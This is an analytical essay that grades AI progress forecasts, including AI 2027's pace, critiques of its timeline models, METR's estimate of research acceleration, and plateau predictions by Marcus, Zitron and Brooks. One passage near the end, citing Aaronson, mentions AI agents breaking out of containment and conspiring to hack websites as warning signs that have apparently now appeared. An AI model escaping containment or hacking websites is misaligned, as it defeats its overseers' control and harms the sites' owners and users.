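| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The benchmark score had started at 72 percent, so it rose by 2.5 points when the authors had expected 13. AI's speedup of software research was also well behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of the scenario.

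The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging within each category first gives 58 to 66 percent, but averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The authors averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, would not dominate. That choice is reasonable, and it made their forecast look worse, so it doesn't suggest bias in their own favor.

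At 65 percent of the story's pace, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier check by someone outside the project, found in September 2025 that events were about one month behind the scenario. The scenario was then less than six months old, so a one-month lag was a sizable share of the time elapsed. If five months of predicted progress took six, the pace was 83 percent, compared with the later estimate of 65 percent. The check also covered only the predictions it called easiest to verify. Some passages were even easier to verify, and *AI 2027* concedes that its description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it was published.

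By the summer of 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 percent, with 75 percent as a summary. The update no longer counted some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from the change in which predictions were counted rather than from faster progress.

The AI Futures Project's worst miss was public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds. The survey it had chosen showed no rise, and the group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI did seem more prominent than a year earlier. It may be right, but forecasters have much less reason to question a measure when it agrees with them, and here the same people made the prediction, chose the measure and judged the result. Even honest forecasters, as these seem to be, need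 someone else to judge their results.

### The same mistake about China

In its section "China Wakes Up", *AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together and give them priority for computing power. By August the team had not heard of this happening, and thought they probably would have if it had. They were more accurate about the technology, predicting that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. They now measured the gap at about seven months.

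Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, also put a race with China at the centre of *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. *How did Leo do* scored its predictions two years later. It gave China little attention until a reader objected, and then added a separate section covering chips, electricity, algorithms and other matters. A commenter on the scorecard argued that the Chinese government was, if anything, hindering its AI companies. The government had discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently because it cared more about building up Huawei, the national champion, than about reaching AGI soon.

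If the commenter is right, both forecasts contain the same error. It could arise because people who think AGI is close and enormously important naturally imagine that a rival government thinks so too. The scorecard's first version also shows how much a total can depend on which predictions the scorers include. Some claims may stay unscored for years. Another commenter doubted that we should expect enough evidence yet to judge Aschenbrenner's claims about espionage.

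### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027* became famous partly because it came with research appendices and computer simulations. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist, criticized two versions of the simulation that forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's programming 30 times faster and more cheaply.

The simpler version starts from METR's measure of the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. It begins at 15 minutes and doubles every four and a half months. The forecasters gave about 40 percent of the weight to steady doubling and about 40 percent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve, *n* doublings take

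4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes. The model therefore predicts that AI will handle infinitely long tasks in under four years, whatever the starting point and target. One forecaster set the target for a superhuman coder at six-week tasks, and Lifland set it at ten-year tasks, about 80 times as long. Moving from the lower target to the higher one adds about 28 months with steady doubling and about eight months on the superexponential curve. When a reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date.

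The model then adds a further speed-up from AI's help with research. titotal ran this part backwards and found that it implied progress was about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at between 3 and 30 percent. In the more complicated version, which the authors preferred, the forecasters entered their own estimates of when AI would reach the required score, and the simulation did not use a curve fitted to benchmark results.

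titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 measurements. Both fitted almost equally well, but one predicted infinite task lengths by 2030 and the other predicted tasks of a few months. This is more damaging than the mistakes, which the authors could fix. With so few measurements, the choice of curve decides the forecast, and the authors' reasons for choosing theirs were thin.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it, agreed with parts of it and promised several changes. His next version of the model allowed for uncertainty about how quickly the doublings shorten. He also agreed that a graph the authors had shared widely as the scenario's prediction did not represent their model. When the scenario was later graded, task lengths at the end of 2025 were growing at 66 percent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a typical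 model run that matched the story. The authors defended publishing the model, arguing that even a flawed one, if openly explained, lets other people see where the estimates come from and improve on them.

The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, but three months later both dates looked too late to him.

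### Five months ahead on one measure

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave forecasters a new kind of evidence by investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

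Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what this meant for the scenario. METR had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's better-known figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 is not comparable, because it covers only research on software, whereas 1.7 describes progress as a whole, including what comes from more computing power.

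The result surprised them, because in August even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when AI would reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
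|---|---|
| Main model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI's research judgment, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now thought that such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

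They listed several weaknesses. They had rushed the post and thought it might contain modelling errors, though probably not ones that would change the main conclusions. They noted that employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and they had not worked out why their August model had failed. That failure matters most for the February 2027 date, which they got by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Even in the most aggressive version, fewer than 4 percent did. If the model was wrong about how research speeds up, the few runs that happened to match may be a poor guide to what comes next.

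All of this also depends on METR's estimate for one company. The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.2 instead of 1.7 at the low end of METR's range, where the five-month lead could disappear, and 2.4 at the high end. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had said it might be about to reach. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

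Other data published that autumn pointed the other way. OpenAI and Google had released figures on the length of real research tasks that their models complete inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that the task lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long as these. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June than the scenario implied. The comparison shows how uncertain it is to infer progress on a company's actual research from METR's tasks, which are tidier than real work. It does not show that the scenario misjudged the trend on METR's tasks, which was what it had originally forecast. The scenario's authors had already moved away from task length as their main guide in August, partly because nobody knew what length would amount to full automation.

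Both findings could be correct, because AI might double the pace of research by doing thousands of short tasks well while still failing at long, messy ones. The long tasks could then become a bottleneck that prevents further acceleration, although METR had not yet observed such a bottleneck.

### Naming, ordering and dating

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is best at naming developments. He says he asked what people would do next with the technology they had. Writing everything out also raised questions he would otherwise have missed, such as how chatbots would talk about their own feelings and how companies would train them to answer. It is harder to show that nobody else had listed these developments. The day after posting, he learned that Chinese chatbots already had 10 million users, and he took his figures for model growth from other people's trends. He challenged critics to produce an equally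 detailed scenario from 2021. Without such scenarios for comparison, we can't tell how much of his success was unusual foresight and how much any well-informed person could have managed.

He also got the main order right, from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. But each of these builds on the last, so few other orders were possible. He did worse where the technology did not fix the order. He put export controls and expert play at Diplomacy after years of excitement about chatbots, but both came in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges. In *AI 2027*, AI automates programming, then research, and then improves explosively. Programming did come first, but the rest is still to be tested.

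The record gives the least support to the dates. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years he gave in 2021. His forecasts have since moved a long way, as have Lifland's. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the August update both give medians for when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

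| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median moved about two years closer in eight months, after his and Lifland's had both moved further away during 2025. New evidence justified some of these changes. But in August Kokotajlo had felt somewhat more confident because three methods gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Lifland was more candid about the uncertainty, giving a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would come before June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070.

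## Predictions that AI progress would level off

While some forecasters estimated dates for a takeoff, others predicted a plateau. Hardly any of the second group wrote a scenario, but several made claims specific enough to compare with what AI has done since.

### Why people expect a plateau

Some people expect AI companies to run short of training data. O'Brien's *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck'* (2024) reports that Epoch AI projected in June 2024 that the public text available for training language models would run out between 2026 and 2032. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* adds that companies cannot just switch to AI-written text, because models trained on it get worse until they produce nonsense. According to the newsletter AI Snake Oil, YouTube holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but most of it has little usable speech. Transcribing all of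 it would produce much less text than the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that Meta had already used to train Llama 3.

A shortage of text holds models back only if nothing can replace it. Companies now also train models on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers and generate new problems cheaply. Someone who predicted a plateau because they saw no substitute for text was treating their failure to find one as evidence that none existed, and they had missed this one. People who predict that a lack of money will limit progress reason in the same way. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry, said that the AI bubble would pop "no later than Q2 2026".

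Other people have a theory of what deep learning cannot do. Deep learning is the technique of training large networks of simple artificial neurons, and it underlies today's language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set out one such theory in a March 2022 essay. More data and money would not necessarily refute a theory like this, so the way to test it is to look at what it implies a system will never do.

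The weakest predictions take what current systems can do as a guide to what later ones will do. In February 2026, after experts had given AI ten mathematical problems to solve in a week, Howlett (2026) wrote in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the verdict seemed to be in and AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". This may be literally true, since mathematicians still have jobs. But one week's results show very little about how fast the systems were improving. By October, OpenAI had released hundreds of AI solutions to open problems.

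In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini took a plateau seriously without predicting one. He thought that language models might keep improving rapidly for five years, or might reach their limits after a year or two, perhaps because the data ran out.

### Gary Marcus and the wall

Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) opens with a bad forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. In 2016 Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new ones. Marcus pointed out that six years later, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

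The claim in the essay's title also held up poorly. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and it was much better than its predecessor. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling, which means building bigger models with more data and computing power, "wouldn't get us to AGI". Most readers would take a different claim from the title. If progress had hit a wall in 2022, the next few models should have shown it. The claim about AGI would be disproved only if someone reached AGI by scaling alone, which may never be tested because companies have since combined scaling with other methods.

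Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with classical AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. He also predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on checkable answers would help more in mathematics than in other fields. This prediction has been largely accurate so far. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a nearly 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, but told readers to check the fine print.

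The largest result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture about the prime numbers dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and the maintainers of Lean and its library have confirmed it.

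Few people had expected AI to help prove the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had said that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that at dinner the night before, someone asked him how long AI would need and suggested several more years. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

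Two days after the announcement, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were reading too much into it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge and Claude had also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. The proof is about 250,000 pages long, and Marcus had not heard of any new technique in it.

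The point about guidance is fair, since the result doesn't show what Claude can do without an expert. But talented mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for 167 years without the AI and had not proved it, so it would be odd to credit the proof mainly to human expertise.

Marcus's argument about checking is stronger. Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed, largely agrees with him about how the result came about. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and fears that this includes the work of improving AI. They disagree about how much valuable work has answers that a machine can check, as programming often does and contract negotiation mostly doesn't.

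Marcus also compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used the same match to make the opposite point when AI solved another famous problem in September. Scientific American reported that he called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", meaning a major change in how people think about machine intelligence. The comparison understates how general current AI is, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and answer questions about tax law.

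### Measured progress

Three measures can show whether progress had levelled off by late 2026. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A rise from 1 hour to 27 over 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The later figure comes from new, harder tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, but no plausible correction would make the trend flat.

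The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken about four months at the earlier rate.

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard set-up and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent. With a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent. Scores will therefore soon stop rising even if AI keeps improving, so a flat line in 2027 would not be evidence of a plateau in AI progress. METR's measure has no maximum, though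 METR has to keep finding longer tasks.

These figures count against anyone who predicted a plateau before late 2026. Someone who expects one in 2030 has lost little so far.

Forecasters who expected continued progress mostly underestimated it too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but were still too low. Todd's own forecasts were also too low, although he had tried to extrapolate existing trends. The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd calls this a small error, but what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months, up to three times as long.

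### Ed Zitron's predictions

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Dan Luu listed the predictions in Zitron's talks and writing and compared them with what followed. Luu had earlier scored the predictions of well-known futurists, and he chose Zitron as the most widely cited AI sceptic he had seen. He also examined Zitron's reasoning, since a forecaster can have good reasons and still be wrong. Luu disclosed that he owned shares in AI companies, mainly through index funds, and had once failed an interview at an AI laboratory.

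| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (November 2024) | Revenue grew 15% and 17% in 2025, then 23% and 18% in the first half of 2026 |
| Nobody will plausibly pay $10 billion for Cursor, an AI programming company | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
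| The AI bubble will pop by the second quarter of 2026 | The quarter passed without a collapse |

Zitron apparently based his claim about Meta on an outside company's estimate that fewer people were visiting Facebook. Luu considers such estimates too inaccurate for this purpose, and Meta's own figures showed no sustained fall. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, which reviews Luu's work, says Luu found one wrong prediction after another. Luu also found that most of Zitron's latest predictions either could not be proved wrong or concerned future dates.

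Most of the claims in the table are about business, and a company's finances don't show whether its models are improving, but Zitron also made claims about the technology. The forum commenter simianwords quotes him as saying in 2024 that AI video "won't get truly fixed just by waiting a year". In December 2024 Zitron said that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". As Luu points out, the last two statements together imply that nothing had improved between December 2023 and January 2026. This is worse than a failed forecast, because Zitron could have checked it at the time.

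Luu chose Zitron because he is famous, so the result is little evidence about other sceptics. Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes a writer who shares many of the concerns about spending and wishes the press would turn to better-qualified critics. Tsai also quotes a reader who still thinks Zitron is right about some things, such as that customers will switch to cheaper models and leave AI companies unable to pay for what they have ordered. Luu's own figures give this reader some support, since Meta's revenue grew 30 percent in the first half of 2026 but its profit only 10 percent.

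### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has a much better record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 1 January 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions have held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic. He updated the scores again in July 2026. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* marks some predictions as correct before their dates because so little has happened.

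| Prediction made in 2018 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: no earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales: no earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that can physically help elderly people with several tasks: no earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
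| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week: by 2026 | Both companies have paused their flights |

Most of these predictions give only an earliest date, so they can fail only if something happens before it. A prediction that robots would not help elderly people before 2028 is correct if they start in 2028 or never do. Still, the predictions were risky when Brooks made them, because companies were promising these developments much sooner, and a reader who believed him would have made better plans than one who believed the companies.

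Brooks also scores his own predictions, sometimes generously. His category "hemming and hawing" is for things that seem to have arrived but aren't what people promised. He puts Waymo's taxis there because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers leave open. In a forum thread started by calvinfo, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering", pointing out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per human takeover in 2024. But Brooks has some evidence that the help matters. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested confirmation from staff at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions.

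Brooks's scoring of AI is harder to defend. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. But by his own description they are built from the same kind of networks with many more layers, so they look more like an advance within deep learning than a successor to it. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* quoted his warning that another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse, might be "just around the corner". It had not come by late 2026. Brooks says his biggest surprise was the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

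In 2018 he nearly made another mistake by predicting the date when Bitcoin, then at about $13,000, would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he knew nothing about pricing Bitcoin, a kind of caution that forecasters' scores rarely reflect.

Brooks may have forecast robots better than language models partly because these systems learn so inefficiently. He points out that language models need an enormous number of examples, which makes training cost billions of dollars, and he expects no clear winner among better methods by 2036. The inefficiency matters little where examples are quick and easy to produce. Suppose a system needs a million attempts to learn a task. If a computer can check 1,000 attempts a second, the system finishes in 17 minutes. A robot that takes a minute per attempt needs almost two years, and someone has to reset its workspace when it drops things. A hundred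 robots could finish in a week, but they would all have to be bought, supervised and repaired.

Brooks adds that roads and homes produce an endless supply of rare events. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts them with chess, where computers could overcome special cases by brute force because nothing unexpected ever appears on the board. Mathematics resembles chess in this respect. Brooks also warns that laboratory progress and widespread adoption happen at very different speeds. In his account, software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of use at scale. When a reader suggested that these periods might be getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different". His examples justify a strong starting assumption that adoption will be slow, but they cannot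 show that no technology will ever spread faster.

### "Every exponential becomes an S-curve"

People who predict a plateau often appeal to a general law that nothing can grow exponentially forever. They conclude that apparently exponential growth must be the first part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens. The standard example is an epidemic, which slows once most people have caught the disease.

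The law is true, but it doesn't say when the bend will come. The simplest S-curve is

level = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *m* is the time when growth is halfway to the ceiling. Early on, this is almost the same as an exponential curve. The proportion by which it falls short of that exponential equals the proportion of the ceiling already reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling the gap is 1 percent, and at 10 percent it is 10 percent. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, nobody could be sure of a bend until the curve was about halfway up, and by then only one more doubling would remain. Past data therefore cannot show that a bend is far away, any more than they can show that it is near.

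In May 2026, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collected premature predictions that a trend would level off ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve). The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but they kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth in new solar power to stop, but it continued. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that they would soon flatten. The next model released was well above the team's curve.

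Alexander calls this list a hall of fame, but it leaves out people who correctly predicted that progress would level off. His essay does include a case where progress levelled off and has not resumed, the air speed record. The record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit and was replaced by the next. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, nobody wanted to pay for anything faster, and the record still stands.

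The example also shows why one method levelling off is weak evidence that overall progress will. A long rise can consist of several S-curves, each starting as the last one levels off, so a forecast depends on whether there will be another. Todd lists four sources of AI progress: training on text, training by trial and reward, giving models longer to think, and building software that lets them act as agents. Someone who predicts that progress will level off because the first is running out must also address the other three.

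### How long a trend should last

Alexander offers a default for people who distrust every detailed model of AI progress. If a trend has lasted for a time *T* and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that it lasts at least a further time *t* is

T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts another two years is then 7/9, or 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent chance that it ends sooner. The trend is as likely as not to last another seven years. (Alexander says "on average", but the average under this rule is infinite, because a few trends go on for an enormously long time. Seven years is the median.)

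The physicist J. Richard Gott derived the same rule from the assumption that we are not observing at a special time. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* retells how the idea came to him at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. If his visit fell at a random point in the wall's life, there was a 50 percent chance that it fell in the middle half, in which case the wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

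The physicist Carlton Caves wrote that paper to criticise Gott's rule and returned to the rule later. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that a random visit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's life, but only before the visitor knows how old the thing is. Once the visitor knows its age, the forecast depends on how long such things tend to last. If every wall stood for exactly ten years, an eight-year-old wall would have two years left, and Gott's rule would be irrelevant. The rule holds only if half of the trends that reach any given age go on to reach twice that age. Caves would use it only when nothing about the subject suggests a typical length of time.

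He gives an example from baseball. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series for 79 years, and the rule implied about a 10 percent chance that they would win by 2005. Assuming they had the same chance each year as every other team gives 26 percent. They did win in 2005. One win is only weak evidence for the second calculation, but that calculation was clearly better because it used the number of teams.

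AI development also has typical timescales. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and investors set budgets a few years ahead. Alexander agrees that people who have such knowledge should use it instead of the rule, but he argues that anyone who predicts an early plateau should either produce a model with numbers like these or accept the default.

The default also depends on when the trend began. If it began with deep learning's breakthrough in 2012, the chance of an end within two years is 2/16, or about 13 percent. If the relevant trend is models that reason at length before answering, which began in 2024, the chance is 2/4, or 50 percent. People also don't notice trends at random times. They start to argue about whether growth can last once it is impossible to ignore. That may be late in the trend's life, in which case the true chance of an early end would be higher than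 the rule suggests.

Even so, the rule is useful for judging old predictions. When Marcus wrote about a wall in March 2022, the scaling trend was about three years old, so the rule gave it a 40 percent chance of ending within two years. Predicting a plateau was reasonable then, although the prediction turned out to be wrong. It was less reasonable to claim that deep learning was already hitting a wall.

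### When the warning signs arrive

Some sceptics said in advance what would change their minds. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written in September 2026, soon after AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, Aaronson (2026) recalled that 20 years earlier he and many colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They said there would be signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, or AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems, and that this would be "the time to panic".

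Aaronson thinks those signs have now appeared and that many people have responded by choosing new ones. He calls this a "shell game", in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing, nobody ever denied it, and they will reconsider when it does the next thing. He says that he did deny it, and that he was wrong and Yudkowsky right about what would be the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

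Probability theory puts a price on changing the test. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10 percent chance that AI will transform civilisation within 20 years, and a 20 percent chance that it will first solve a Millennium problem. If failure would lower the 10 percent to 5, then success must raise it to 30, because

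0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

A sceptic whose estimate stays at 10 percent after the success implies that a failure would not have been evidence either. Yet people who set such tests usually treat each year without a success as support for their doubts.

A forecaster can have good reasons to update less than planned. A sceptic in 2006 probably imagined that any machine able to solve Navier–Stokes could also run a household, because a person that clever could, but Aaronson mentions that he still unloads his own dishwasher. Brooks's first law of AI says that when people see a machine perform a task, they assume it is competent at everything related, and usually overestimate it. Someone who has learned that mathematical ability can arrive without household skills may reasonably settle at 20 percent instead of 30. But they have also learned that a success they thought unlikely has happened, and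 it would be strange if the two lessons cancelled exactly.

As a test, Aaronson imagines sending the news of those weeks back 20 years. He is sure it would have looked like the beginning of a technological singularity, the runaway change that Vinge had written about. But readers in 2006 would have assumed that other advances had come too, including the household robots, so they would have been alarmed partly by things that have not happened.

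Another way to replace a test is to redefine its terms. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede propose that a proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from, and conclude that the AI results do not qualify. Mathematicians have good reasons to want such proofs, and 250,000 pages that nobody has absorbed will disappoint them. But the forecasters who had expected a proof in 2035 were using the old definition.
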